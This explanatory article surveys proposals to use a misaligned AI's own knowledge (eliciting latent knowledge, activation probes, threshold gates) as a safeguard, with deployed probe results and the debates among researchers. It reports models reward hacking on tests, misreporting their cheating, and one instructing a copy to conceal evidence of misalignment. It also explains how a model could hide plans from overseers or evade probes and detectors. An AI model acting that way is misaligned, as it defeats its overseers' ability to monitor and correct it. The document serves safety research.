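# Using a misaligned AI's own knowledge as a safeguard against it

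## What a misaligned AI still knows, and how that knowledge might be used

A misaligned AI pursues goals its developers did not intend and would reject. Such a system need not be mistaken about anything. It may correctly predict both the results of its actions and that its developers would object. AI safety researchers have asked whether operators could use this knowledge to guard against the system, by getting it to report what it knows, by reading the knowledge from its internal workings, or by stopping its actions whenever an estimate of harm or doubt gets too high.

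Much of the discussion goes back to December 2021, when the Alignment Research Center (ARC) published its first technical report, *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021). The report gave the problem its name, often shortened to ELK. Latent knowledge is information that an AI uses in its computation but does not state in its output.

### How a wrong goal and accurate beliefs fit together

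The combination is easiest to see in an AI that has one part for forecasting and another for scoring. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) describes a planner of this type. Its transition model estimates p(next state | current state, action), the probability of each possible next state given the current state and an action. Its reward model estimates how much reward each state brings. The planner runs many sequences of actions through the transition model, adds up the predicted reward for each, and picks the sequence with the highest total. A fault in the reward model doesn't affect the forecasts. Ngo and colleagues point out that a more accurate transition model can then make things worse, because the system plans more competently towards the wrong outcome.

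Many AI systems are a single neural network without such visibly separate parts, and how far those networks plan at all is an open question. They can still keep their abilities while pursuing a goal their designers didn't intend, which researchers call goal misgeneralization. Ngo and colleagues recount an experiment in which an agent earned reward for opening boxes and used up one key per box. During training there were more boxes than keys, so collecting every key helped it earn reward. During testing there were more keys than boxes, and the agent went on skilfully collecting keys it had no use for. In another case, from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), an agent could still get through the levels of a game but no longer aimed to collect the coins in them. The definition in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) also requires that the system be capable of doing what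 its designers intended, which rules out plain incompetence.

These toy cases do not establish what the agents had learned. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) cautions that nobody can yet show conclusively that such a system acquired a wrong goal, and that outside the laboratory it is often hard to tell a wrong goal from a failure of skill.

Bostrom (2012) made the general claim before the experiments, in *The Superintelligent Will*. His orthogonality thesis holds that, in principle, almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. By intelligence he meant skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends. The thesis is about what is possible, and Bostrom noted that it does not make any particular goal easy to instil. It has critics, but a safeguard built on an AI's own knowledge needs only the much weaker claim that capable systems with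 wrong goals and sound beliefs can occur.

### The SmartVault

Christiano and colleagues imagined a building called the SmartVault, which protects a diamond with many sensors and mechanical devices. Its owner can watch the room through a camera but cannot operate the machinery, and so leaves that to an AI.

The AI is built around a predictor, which models the world. Given the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, the predictor generates the footage the camera would show if the vault carried out those actions. People look at samples of predicted footage and judge whether the result is good, and another model learns to predict their judgments. The AI then searches through many action sequences and executes the one whose predicted footage scores best.

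Some of those sequences are far too complicated for a person to follow. One may trap the robber, while another may let the robber leave with the diamond as the camera goes on showing it in place. The footage and the score are the same either way. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022) retells the story with a thief who tapes a photograph of the diamond over the lens. The human observer sees a safe diamond and approves, so training pushes the AI towards plans that help thieves tape up photographs. The thief has not fooled the AI, which was selected only for footage that people like.

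Something close to this has happened on a small scale. Ngo and colleagues cite a 2017 experiment in which a system was supposed to learn to grasp a ball with a claw from human feedback. It instead learned to hold the claw between the ball and the camera, which looked like grasping, and its supervisors rewarded it.

More cameras would help the vault's owner for a while, but Christiano and colleagues did not want to rely on them, partly because sufficiently sophisticated plans might defeat any set of sensors, and partly because the owner would have to keep adding equipment indefinitely to protect the diamond from the owner's own AI. They looked instead to the predictor, which has to take a camera's cover into account to forecast correctly what the camera will show. If it treated the covered camera as working normally after a theft, it would forecast an empty pedestal. So the predictor's computation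 must somewhere reflect what ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* later described as the difference between a diamond that stays in the vault and one that only appears to stay.

"Knows" is a loose word when applied to an AI, and Christiano and colleagues did not define it formally. They listed signs that together make a strong case that an AI knows something. The first is that the question concerns something definite in the world, with effects that people roughly understand. The second is that the AI can use the relevant words as people use them. The third is that some feature of its computation reliably tracks the fact in question and improves its performance at its task. A missing diamond is a clear case. Christiano and colleagues set aside borderline cases, such as whether a strawberry that a machine assembled atom by atom is really a strawberry.

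### Knowing the world, the operators and itself

An AI in the vault could know facts about the world, such as that the diamond is gone. It could also know that its operators want the diamond itself, not a picture of it. And it could know what it is doing and why, for example that the plan it is about to execute works by covering the lens, and that this plan ranked highest because of how the footage will look.

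An AI may have any one of these without the others. ARC's SmartVault problem requires only knowledge of facts about the outside world, and Christiano and colleagues saw it as an advantage that they could set aside what the AI is "trying" to do or whether it is "lying". A predictor might represent the covered lens in detail without representing the owner's wishes at all.

Present-day language models hold a lot of information about what people want from them. METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI models, found this when it studied models that cheat on programming tests. In one case in METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), OpenAI's model o3 was supposed to write fast code. Instead, it wrote code that looked up the answer the scoring program had already computed and disabled part of the timing. When METR asked o3 ten times whether the plan adhered to the user's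 intention, it answered "no" every time. On some other tasks, however, o3 consistently said that its actions had been in line with what the user wanted. METR contrasted these newer models with an older game-playing AI that had no concept of what its designers intended and so could not have known it was cheating.

It is harder to establish what a misaligned AI knows about its own conduct. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked for cheating in its tests of hacking skills, and every model it examined attempted some. According to AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, the models did not reliably admit to it afterwards and called it wrong less than half the time. AISI allows that some of this may be honest misunderstanding. But in some runs, a model's written reasoning raised the question of whether an action would be cheating, and the model then took the action. METR's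 (2026) evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol mentions incidents in which the model tried to instruct another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment. That is difficult to explain unless the model contained some information about what it had done and how its overseers would judge it.

### Asking, reading and blocking

One way for the vault's owner to use what the predictor knows is to ask. Christiano and colleagues imagine adding a reporter, a component that shares the predictor's internal computation and learns to answer questions about it. Before the vault executes a plan, the owner asks whether the diamond will still be on the pedestal. If the reporter answers "no", the owner rejects the plan, without needing to understand how the trick works.

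To explain how a misaligned AI might incriminate itself, Astral Codex Ten compares the reporter to a second head on the same body. The reporter draws on the same memory as the part that picks the plans, but its training rewards truthful answers, not successful plans. Its training has to use break-ins simple enough for people to be sure what happened, in the hope that it will also answer truthfully about the rest. It might not, because two kinds of reporter give the same answers on simple break-ins: a direct translator, which says what the predictor represents as true, and a human simulator, which says what a person watching the footage would believe. Some newer methods do not use a separate reporter. *Split Personality Training* (2026), for instance, trains an additional persona within the model to report on what the model knows.

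The owner could also examine the predictor's internals instead of asking it questions. A neural network processes an input by computing a long series of internal numbers, called activations. A representation is a pattern in those activations that stands for a fact or concept, and it need not resemble a human idea. In one of ARC's illustrations, the owner thinks of the diamond as "inside the vault" or "in a robber's pack", while the predictor records what occupies each point in space. This difference is called an ontology mismatch. ARC has described learning to map between the two models of the world as the core difficulty it was concerned with.

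The usual tool for reading a network's knowledge is a probe, a small classifier trained to detect one piece of information in the network's activations. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), it is often a logistic regression. For the vault, an engineer would run the predictor on many plans, record the activations, and label each plan by whether it involved tampering. Fitting the probe then means finding weights w and a constant b such that σ(w·a + b) is close to 1 for tampering and close to 0 otherwise. Here a is the list of activations, w·a is their weighted sum, and σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. This only works if the network stores the concept directly enough for a weighted sum to detect it. According to *Emergent Manifold Separability during Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), the prevailing view is that networks encode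 concepts such as sentiment or factual truth as vectors, or directions in the space of activations.

A probe that scores well may still have learned to detect the wrong thing. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) warns that probes detect correlations, not causes, and need carefully chosen data. If all the tampering in the engineer's examples happened at night, the probe may have learned to detect darkness. *Emergent Manifold Separability during Reasoning in Large Language Models* cites earlier work showing that linear probes can reach high accuracy even on random labels that correspond to no concept.

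The remaining option is a threshold gate, a rule that stops an action, or hands it to a human, when an estimate of harm or doubt crosses a set level. For example, the owner might hold any plan with more than a 2% estimated chance of tampering for inspection. A gate usually depends on one of the other methods, perhaps a reporter or a probe, for its estimate.

It also depends on calibration, which is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If an estimator is well calibrated, about 5 in 100 of the plans it gives a 5% chance of tampering do involve tampering. If its estimates are ten times too low, a plan with a true risk of 10% is rated at 1% and passes the owner's gate. The owner could correct that error by lowering the threshold, if they found out about it.

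OpenAI already combines reading and blocking in a commercial product. Its 2026 system card for GPT-5.6 describes classifiers that monitor the model's activations in sensitive domains and can stop an unsafe answer while the model is still producing it. The classifiers are meant to catch unsafe answers, which is a narrower task than finding out what a misaligned model knows about its own plans.

### Three meanings of "simple"

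People who disagree about these safeguards often disagree about whether they are simple, but "simple" can mean three things. Description complexity is how much information it takes to specify a component. Computational load is how much processing the component needs to give an answer. Development difficulty is how hard it is to find the data and training method that produce the component.

Christiano and colleagues give a hypothetical example of how far these can diverge. In it, the diamond is in the room exactly when the 38th and 187th variables in the predictor are equal.

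- The description complexity of a reporter that uses this rule is tiny, since the rule fits on one line.
- Its computation cost is tiny too, because it compares two numbers that the predictor has worked out anyway.
- Its development difficulty may be enormous, because someone has to discover which two variables matter, and nobody can supply reliable labels for the cases of tampering that fool every human viewer.

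Real probes also take little compute to run. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) explains that the monitored model generates its activations anyway, so the probe itself is the only extra computation. A monitor can instead be easy to develop but take a lot of compute to run. To find cheating by o3, METR prompted another company's language model to read through transcripts, with very little work on the prompt's wording, but this method requires running a second large model over everything the first one writes.

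### Four positions

Some argue that the safeguard takes little extra work, because an AI capable enough to be dangerous has already done the hard work of finding out what is true, and its operators only have to use what it has learned. Others hold that knowledge alone is not a safeguard, since a system can know that its operators would object and not care. Still others would get the knowledge from a separate system that has no goals of its own and so no reason to distort its answers. The view closest to ARC's is that the safeguard depends entirely on whether training can favour honest reports over answers that merely convince people. ARC's *Prizes for ELK proposals* called this an unsolved problem in the worst case.

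## The case that the safeguard is cheap because the knowledge already exists

An AI that can steal a diamond past a working alarm system has had to learn a good deal about cameras, locks and guards. The argument that a safeguard would take little effort to build rests on the AI already having this knowledge.

### From competence to knowledge

The SmartVault's predictor has to register a photograph taped over the camera lens to forecast the footage correctly. More generally, if an AI correctly forecasts different observations for two situations, it must process them differently at some point, and that internal difference carries information about how the situations differ.

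This argument covers only the facts that the forecasts depend on. If the photograph stays up permanently, the predictor could stop tracking the diamond once the robber has left the building without making its forecasts any worse. The owner could accept this, since a warning about the photograph is enough to stop the plan. A predictor might also have memorised its training examples, so the argument is strongest when the AI forecasts well in new situations.

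Ordinary training produces this kind of knowledge without anyone aiming for it. A commenter on Matthew Barnett's *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), a post about language models' knowledge of human values, offered one explanation, which is that reality "bites back" when an AI has false beliefs. An AI that reasons badly about biochemistry will probably reason badly about economics too, and it will do worse at both. The commenter was contrasting beliefs with goals. An AI that cares less about human welfare need not be any worse at forecasting, so the argument applies only to knowledge.

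### Sharing the computation

A separate monitor would have to work out what a complicated plan does to the vault. If it understands less than the AI does, some tricks will get past it, and giving it equal understanding could take as many resources as building the AI did. A reporter that shares the predictor's computation can use what the predictor has already worked out. In ARC's example of the two matching variables, the reporter only has to make one comparison.

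This can take very little processing. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) give the example of a linear probe that reads every layer of Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. By their count, the model has 46 layers, each producing 4,096 numbers per token (a word or part of a word). The probe multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results, which takes 2 × 46 × 4,096, or about 377,000, operations per token. Running even a small separate model, Gemma 3 4B, takes about 8 billion, more than 20,000 times as many.

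The AI's existing knowledge may also reduce the information needed to specify the reporter. Another commenter on Barnett's post observed that the better an AI's model of the world is, the less information it takes to point to anything in it. The commenter warned that this also makes it easier to point to the wrong thing, which matters if training favours whatever is simplest.

### A few yes-or-no answers

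Designers also have to specify much less for a safeguard than for a goal. To give an AI a good goal, they have to rank every outcome it might bring about, and anything they leave out can go wrong. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) illustrated this with a person who wishes to get their mother away from the centre of a burning building, and a genie that grants the wish by throwing her out of it.

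A gate doesn't need such a ranking. The vault's owner can ask whether the camera will still show what is in the room, whether the diamond will be there and whether anyone will get hurt. The owner can then hold any plan that gets a bad or unclear answer. Holding a harmless plan by mistake causes some delay.

Some of these short questions are purely factual, such as whether a photograph covers the lens, but others require a lot of human judgment. Whether being locked in a storeroom for six hours harms a guard depends on what people care about, and no list of rules will settle every such case in advance. The safeguard therefore needs a source of ordinary human judgment, and language models seem to be one.

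### Barnett's argument from GPT-4

Barnett asked in his post whether GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, should make MIRI's researchers more optimistic about getting AI to do what people want. The post describes the kind of judgment needed to monitor a misaligned AI, though he did not present it as a case for doing so.

Barnett distinguished an AI's understanding of human values from what he called value identification, which means having an explicit function that people can consult to learn how good or bad any outcome is. An AI that merely understands values does not give people such a function, because it might lie or stay silent when they consult it. Getting an AI to care about the function's outputs is a further problem, and he did not claim that GPT-4 had solved it.

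His evidence was that GPT-4 gave reasonable answers to ethical questions and generally did what he intended, even when his literal words allowed something else. He expected that people would soon be able to ask a more capable successor whether an outcome is good or bad, and use its answers as a value function about as good as human judgment.

Barnett argued that MIRI had expected such a function to be hard to obtain. He cited a 2017 talk by MIRI's Nate Soares about Mickey Mouse's enchanted broom, which floods the room because the order to fill a cauldron leaves out everything else Mickey cares about. Barnett did not think near-future AIs would fail dramatically at a task like that.

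He largely agreed with a summary by a commenter called Linch. Someone in 2000 who learned that a 100-line program could specify human values perfectly would have concluded that those values were not very complex. GPT-4 is far bigger than 100 lines and captures human values imperfectly, but they can take up only part of it, since it also encodes so much else. On this reasoning, people can get a fairly good description of human values long before anyone builds a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human.

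In the comments, Barnett also gave better than even odds to a general plan in which developers use such a model to score another AI's behaviour during training. The plan assumes that they have separately worked out how to make the trained AI keep its objectives in situations unlike its training.

His function would help the vault's owner with only part of the problem. A language model could judge whether an outcome is acceptable if it had a true description of it, but that description would still have to come from the predictor. If the model saw only the predicted footage, it would approve of the taped-up photograph, just as a person would.

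### The exchange with Yudkowsky and Bensinger

Yudkowsky replied that he had never, since 1996, thought it would be hard for a superintelligence to predict what people will approve of. He was concerned about the AI's preferences. Human values are complex, so designers have a lot to instill in those preferences, and nobody has a reliable method for doing so. It helps only a little if the AI can already predict what people value. He compared this to making smoother ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine. The machine might use the bearings if anyone could build it, but improving them is no reason to be much more hopeful about building it.

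Barnett replied that this missed his point. He had written explicitly that MIRI never expected AIs to misunderstand people, and he suspected that Yudkowsky was responding to other critics' cruder argument.

Rob Bensinger, a MIRI colleague who wrote the 2013 essay "The genie knows, but doesn't care", went through Barnett's quotations in detail and read them as being about how to get the right content into an AI's goals. He also asked what problem the function would solve, since an AI could already consult human values by asking a human instead of an AI. He saw no important difference between an AI that understands something and an AI that can tell it apart from everything else.

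Barnett replied that people could check any outcome against an explicit function in a computer, whereas an AI that only understood their values might deceive them. He pointed to an older page that he assumed Yudkowsky had written for Arbital, a site that hosted many of MIRI's explanations. The page described a function that assigns a value to each physical state of the universe as close to ideal, and reported that as of 2017 every formal proposal of the relevant kind had quickly failed. Bensinger said he now better understood why Barnett thought the distinction mattered, but he still did not expect such a function to solve much of the problem.

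Another commenter continued the comparison with asking a human, saying that a few lines of code could dial a random phone number and ask whoever answers what is good, and that nobody would call this progress. Someone else replied that a person on the phone lacks the AI's context, couldn't take in all of it and thinks more slowly, while a language model built into the AI would reuse the AI's own model of the world. This reply resembles the argument for sharing computation, and it answers Bensinger's question more directly than Barnett did.

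Soares recalled predicting, in late 2021 or early 2022, that ethical questions would be no harder for language models than other questions, so GPT-4's answers did not surprise him. He worried about a powerful AI pushing as hard as it can towards whatever GPT-4 considers moral. A model can handle everyday dilemmas as well as a person does and still give poor answers about outcomes far from everyday life. A safeguard that screens the AI's plans has the same problem if the AI keeps searching until it finds a plan that passes.

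The participants never agreed on what MIRI had meant by value identification. They also left open whether a model's verdicts stay accurate while another system searches for outcomes the model will approve, which matters more for a safeguard. And they disagreed about what GPT-4's good answers reflect. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, argued in a draft posted under the article that GPT-4 predicts which preferences people would consciously express. Its training rewards answers that people rate highly, and for now those answers look like common sense.

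METR's later tests of o3 give Barnett some support, since the model identified some of its own cheating when asked. But it defended its conduct on other tasks, and an operator with no other information about those tasks could not have told which of its verdicts were correct.

### What it costs to reuse activations

AI companies have measured how much computing it takes to reuse a model's activations for a different purpose, catching users who seek help with weapons or cyberattacks. Anthropic's original system, Constitutional Classifiers, ran separate language models to check users' questions and Claude's answers. It increased the computing required by 23.7%, according to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*.

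In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (2025), Cunningham, Peng and colleagues tried to get the same protection by reusing computation the guarded model already performs. They trained linear probes on the model's activations. They also retrained a copy of its final layer to judge whether a prompt was harmful, reusing the earlier layers' computation. The training data were about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of which tried to elicit information about building biological weapons. The test data included about 2,500 prompts from people who had tried to break Anthropic's earlier system.

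They compared how many harmful prompts each classifier caught while wrongly flagging 0.1% to 10% of harmless ones. The single retrained layer did about as well as a separate classifier that adds roughly 25% to the guarded model's computation. The better probes did at least as well as a separate model that adds about 2%. They put the added computation at 4.25% for the retrained layer and 0.1% for the probes that need the least, but these numbers are only illustrative because the true ones depend on confidential details of the model.

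Cunningham, Wei and colleagues then designed a system for production use and tried it with Claude Sonnet 4.5. A linear probe reads the model's activations as it writes, and the system smooths the probe's scores over neighbouring tokens so that one odd word does not trigger it. If the smoothed score crosses a threshold, a separate classifier built from the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 examines the exchange, and the system combines the two scores with nearly equal weights. Over a month of real traffic, the probe passed about 5.5% to the second classifier, and the system flagged 0.05% of queries for refusal. Anthropic puts the extra computation at about 1%.

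The table compares this system with three designs that do not use probes. A serious weakness is an attack that got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions.

| Design | Extra computation, relative to the original design | Serious weaknesses per 1,000 attack attempts | Real queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for requests and answers (original design) | 100% | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
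| One classifier that reads request and answer together | 150% | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier first, larger one for suspicious cases | 27.8% | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe first, separate classifier for suspicious cases | 3.5% | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The drop in compute is too large to doubt. The gain in robustness over the two middle designs is less certain, because the last figure rests on a single successful attack in about 198,000 attempts, and a second success would have doubled it. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues also found that the probe and the separate classifier tended to make different mistakes, so combining them worked better than combining two separate classifiers. This is some evidence that the activations contain information that a second model does not get from reading the text.

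Google DeepMind's probes look for prompts that ask Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* describes the difficulty of catching these attacks in very long prompts, where one harmful request may sit among hundreds of thousands of tokens of harmless code. A linear probe that averages over all the tokens missed 99% of such attacks. The researchers settled on a design that scores every stretch of ten tokens and keeps the highest score, and it missed 3%.

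Their probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as having a language model read the prompts. The chosen probe beat only the weakest of the three language models that the researchers tested, although one caption in the paper says the probes perform better than language models. On a weighted error rate that counts false alarms on ordinary prompts most heavily, the probe scored 2.64%, against 2.04% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 2.21% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 3.71% for Flash-Lite.

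The probe wrongly flagged 0.7% of ordinary short prompts. It missed 9% of short, direct attacks and 26% of attacks that built up over several turns of conversation. When another model rewrote the attacks to disguise them, the probe missed 42%, twice as many as Flash did. A system that runs Flash only when the probe's result is uncertain made fewer errors than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, though the error bars overlap widely.

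These classifiers all detect harmful requests from users, which is a different task from detecting a misaligned model. Engineers can write thousands of prompts they know are dangerous, but they cannot label the deceptions that succeed in fooling them. A person or a second model can also read a harmful request directly in the prompt. A probe for misalignment should take similarly little compute to run, since it would do the same arithmetic, but researchers can't assume the same error rates and have to measure the accuracy of deception probes separately.

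Developing probes took a lot of work even for the easier task. Google DeepMind's researchers tried many probe designs, with 100 random starting points for each, partly because training directly on long prompts was 22 times as expensive.

### Finding the knowledge and keeping the readout honest

The view assumes that operators can locate the knowledge they need. A commenter on Barnett's post imagined an AI for which this would be extremely hard. It runs on an impossibly powerful computer and forecasts by simulating the physics of the universe from a vast number of starting points, giving more weight to simulations that match its observations. It would predict human answers to moral questions at least as well as GPT-4. But it contains only low-level physics, and finding human values in its simulations would be no easier than finding them in the physics of the real world.

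A diamond should be easier to find than human values, but somebody would still have to write the procedure that picks it out from the simulated particles. In such a system, hard work would remain even after the forecasts were good. Real networks may not be like this. The success of the classifiers at Anthropic and Google DeepMind shows that a probe can find at least some useful concepts in them, though engineers had plenty of labelled examples of those concepts.

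The view also depends on the readout remaining truthful. This is a substantial assumption, because Barnett counted GPT-4 as progress on the grounds that it tells people its verdicts, and he allowed that an AI with the same understanding might lie. Unlike a question, a probe does not need the AI to cooperate, but it can still fail when something is working to defeat it. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues caution that probes may hold up worse than separate classifiers under direct attack, partly because a probe is part of the model the attacker is targeting. Their test attacks came from people who had no access to the probes and were attacking different models.

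A user who attacks such a probe can only choose the words of the prompt, but a misaligned model computes the activations that the probe reads. If developers trained the model to avoid setting off the probe, it might learn to compute those activations in a form the probe misses.

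## The case that knowledge does not supply a safeguard

In his 2013 essay "The genie knows, but doesn't care", Bensinger rejects an argument that telling a powerful AI to be friendly is enough to deal with the danger. According to this argument, an AI that can't understand the instruction seems too limited to do much harm, while one that can understand it seems easy to make safe, because its developers only have to tell it what they want.

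The dilemma leaves out an AI that understands the instruction but has other goals. In Bensinger's story, a person asks a superintelligence to fulfil their values and ends up in a heap of ashes. The person reasons that the disaster cannot have happened, because a superintelligence cannot be stupid or weak and would hate people only if someone had built it to. But the AI may have responded to the wish in the way that best fitted its own values.

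Operators can't rely on an AI's knowledge of what they want if the AI could have that knowledge and ignore it. Critics have complained that the title claims too much, since the argument shows only that a genie might not care, but that possibility is enough to make the safeguard unreliable.

The planner in Ngo and colleagues' paper, which has separate parts for forecasting and scoring, shows how this can happen. Suppose it can choose between a plan that scores 10 and one that scores 6, and it correctly forecasts that its operators would object to the first. If the scoring part ignores objections, the first plan still wins. The forecast makes a difference only if the operators can act on their objection. If they would shut the AI down half the time, and a shutdown scores zero, the first plan scores 5 on average and the AI picks the second. If the AI can hide the first plan until it is too late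 for the operators to interfere, that plan scores 10 again. A better forecast of people's objections can therefore restrain the AI while they are watching, but it can also help the AI work out what to hide from them.

### Loosemore's version

Bensinger was partly answering Richard Loosemore, a researcher at Wells College in New York. Loosemore denied ever arguing that an AI too dim to understand "be friendly" is too dim to be dangerous. His own version, in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (2014), concerns an AI that has the goal of making people happy and decides to put everyone on a drip of dopamine, a brain chemical linked to pleasure, whether they like it or not.

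An AI clever enough to be unstoppable would know that its own reasoning can fail. Its abstract concepts have unclear edges, its probabilities may be wrong, and it often has to cut a search short. When its programmers tell it that the drip is a mistake, it has strong evidence that its reasoning has failed this time. To carry on, it would have to treat its conclusions as beyond question, which Loosemore called the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility. He thought no coherent intelligence could hold this doctrine while knowing how fallible it was. In a longer version of the paper, published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, he added that an AI that ignored so large an inconsistency would have ignored others during its development, and would never have become superintelligent.

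A reply to Loosemore, *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?*, disputes his account of what Yudkowsky believes. On Yudkowsky's view, the AI listens to the protests and understands that its programmers now think its goal is a mistake. It carries on because nobody programmed it to want what they want, and this doesn't require unwarranted certainty about anything.

The two sides are describing different AIs. If an AI is trying to make people happy in the ordinary sense, their protests are evidence that the drip won't work, and Loosemore is right that a competent AI would take notice. If its goal is to produce a certain state in as many brains as possible, the protests are not evidence about how many brains will be in that state. Such an AI makes no factual mistake, so it need not have made mistakes elsewhere while it was developing. Loosemore assumed that the AI sincerely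 pursues the goal its makers had in mind, while his opponents thought that giving it that goal was the hard part.

Loosemore also blamed the type of AI that his opponents imagined, which reasons by strict logic from explicit goal statements. He expected systems that weigh many weak constraints at once, as brains do, to consider much more context and be far more stable. Modern language models are neural networks, so they are closer to the type he favoured. They use a lot of context, but o3's cheating in METR's tests shows that a model can still act against intentions it can recognize.

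Loosemore's practical proposal was "checking code", a component that compares the AI's motivations with what the programmers said they wanted. In the longer version, this code makes the final decision on every plan. Yudkowsky had already considered such a check in 2011. He called it an extremely good idea, but warned that an AI told to maximize its programmers' satisfaction with its code might best achieve this by rewiring their brains. Loosemore replied that the AI would have to check with the programmers before acting, including before rewiring anyone's brain.

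Loosemore's reply works if the check is a condition the AI must meet before acting. "Take no action without approval" rules out the rewiring, at least if the AI describes its plans honestly, whereas "Maximize approval" favours anything that produces approval, including the rewiring. Yudkowsky's objection therefore does not defeat every kind of checking code, but developers must still build a check that the AI cannot satisfy in some unintended way.

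### From a known concept to control

Bensinger's positive argument starts from the difference between an AI's picture of the world and its goals. A superintelligence's picture would be detailed enough to include what people value, but that doesn't mean its goals would refer to that part of the picture.

He assumed that developers would write a "seed", a fairly simple program that improves itself until it becomes superintelligent. At first, the seed can't understand an instruction like "be friendly". Once it can, its original goals determine how it uses that understanding. Developers can't ask the superintelligence how to write the seed, because it won't exist until they have written the seed.

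An instruction to adopt friendly goals as soon as the AI can work out what those are could still fail. The programmers would have to put that instruction into code too, with criteria for recognizing friendliness, and a small error in the criteria could direct the AI towards something else. An AI with the wrong goals might correctly predict that its programmers would wish they had written it differently, and still pursue those goals.

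To restrain a present-day AI with its own concept of harm, a developer must first find that concept. The network may contain several concepts that agree on nearly every example, such as what hurts people and what people call harmful. Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (MIRI, 2022), a list of reasons to expect that advanced AI will be lethal, discusses this difficulty. The people who label examples make regular, predictable errors, so the concept that best predicts their labels includes those errors. Training an AI to match the labels can therefore favour the wrong concept, even if the network also contains the right one.

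The developer then has to make the concept affect what the AI does. Yudkowsky wrote that nobody had a general method for putting a particular property inside an AI, or for checking that it was there. Training adjusts an AI according to its outputs, and an AI with the wrong goals might produce good outputs deliberately. Yudkowsky also knew of no way to direct an AI's goals at things in the outside world instead of at its sensory data and rewards. The SmartVault's owner has this problem, because any score calculated from camera footage can be high even when the diamond is not safe. Barnett observed that GPT-4 can judge outcomes sensibly, but this ability does not make another AI act on those judgments.

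Bensinger concluded that asking the AI to use its own understanding does not avoid the original problem, because developers who find code that makes an AI reliably care about what they really intended have already solved it. He also expected developers to build powerful AI first, because more people were working on powerful AI, intelligence is useful for almost any goal, and an AI can become more capable through many small improvements. He thought friendliness could not be reached through small improvements, because an AI with partly good values that edits them is at least as likely to make them worse as better.

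### How much less a veto requires

A veto on some actions is a smaller target than Bensinger's, since it does not require an AI to have a sound view of everything people value. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues for a smaller target of this kind in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, a response to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Soares. He accepts that an AI pursuing long-term goals as hard as it can would need goals that are exactly right, or close to it. He would rather build AIs that follow instructions and refuse options such as deceiving people or seizing power.

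Refusals of this kind concern the AI's actions rather than the long-term state of the world. Carlsmith argues that the motives behind them can be strange and imperfect as long as they hold up in the dangerous situations the AI meets. He compares this to image classifiers, which can be reliable enough to use even though they misread some doctored pictures that would never fool a person. He concedes that an AI that also has long-term goals might look for the "nearest unblocked strategy", the plan most similar to a forbidden one that its refusals do not cover.

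Yudkowsky also considered the smaller target of a "corrigible" AI, one that does not want exactly what people want and yet doesn't take over. He thought this looked less unworkable than giving an AI perfect values, but still lethally unworkable. An AI can achieve more of almost any goal if nobody switches it off, so accepting human control would be an exception to the rest of its reasoning. He compared this to taking a system that has learned arithmetic and training it to answer that 222 + 222 = 555. The system might give that answer in training but stop when the problems change. MIRI had tried and failed to find a coherent formula for an agent that lets people shut it down but doesn't try to cause the shutdown.

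Carlsmith and Yudkowsky were both discussing what the AI wants, but a threshold gate can run outside the AI and block a plan regardless of what the AI wants. Connecting the concept of harm to action then takes very little code, since the gate only has to compare a score with a threshold. Bensinger's last step is too strong for this case, because the developer has to find the concept but does not have to make it one of the AI's goals.

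The score still has to stay accurate while the AI looks for plans that pass. Suppose a gate misses one harmful plan in a thousand. That may be tolerable if harmful plans turn up occasionally and by chance. But if the AI searches 100,000 harmful plans for ones that pass, it will find about 100, assuming the gate's error rate stays the same during the search.

Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* shows how a badly designed veto can make things worse. In its story of a burning building, a wish-granting device has an Emergency Regret Button and gives a huge negative value to any future in which the user presses it. This is meant to steer the device away from outcomes the user would hate. But a burning beam falls on the user as they reach for the button, and this future scores very well because nobody pressed the button.

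Requiring somebody to approve the plan before it can proceed would avoid this fault, since a dead user can't approve anything. The device might still forge an approval or hide the danger when it describes the plan. Even with a veto, developers need an accurate account of what the plan will do, though a few narrow factual questions may be enough to get one.

### Training against a detector

Operators who have a detector for harmful intentions may want to use it in training. They could add its score to the quantity that training tries to reduce, so that training minimizes

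L = L_task + λD

where L_task measures how badly the AI does its job, D is the detector's estimate of harmful thinking, and λ sets how heavily that estimate counts.

The AI can lower D either by no longer having harmful thoughts or by having them in a form that the detector misses. Training does not distinguish between these, because it responds only to the total. Suppose that covering the camera lens earns the vault's AI high marks from its human judges. Giving up this plan would lower D but lose the marks, while representing it in a form the detector misses would lower D and keep them. The second change may give the lower total, if the detector has a gap that training can find. Yudkowsky wrote in 2022 that "optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability." Experiments have since produced this effect in language models, though not under all conditions.

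The problem is smaller if operators use the detector only to stop the AI and never train on its score. But if developers discard every model the detector flags and keep training new ones until one passes, they are also selecting for models that the detector misses. This selection is weaker than training directly on the score, because each discarded model provides only a little information about what the detector catches.

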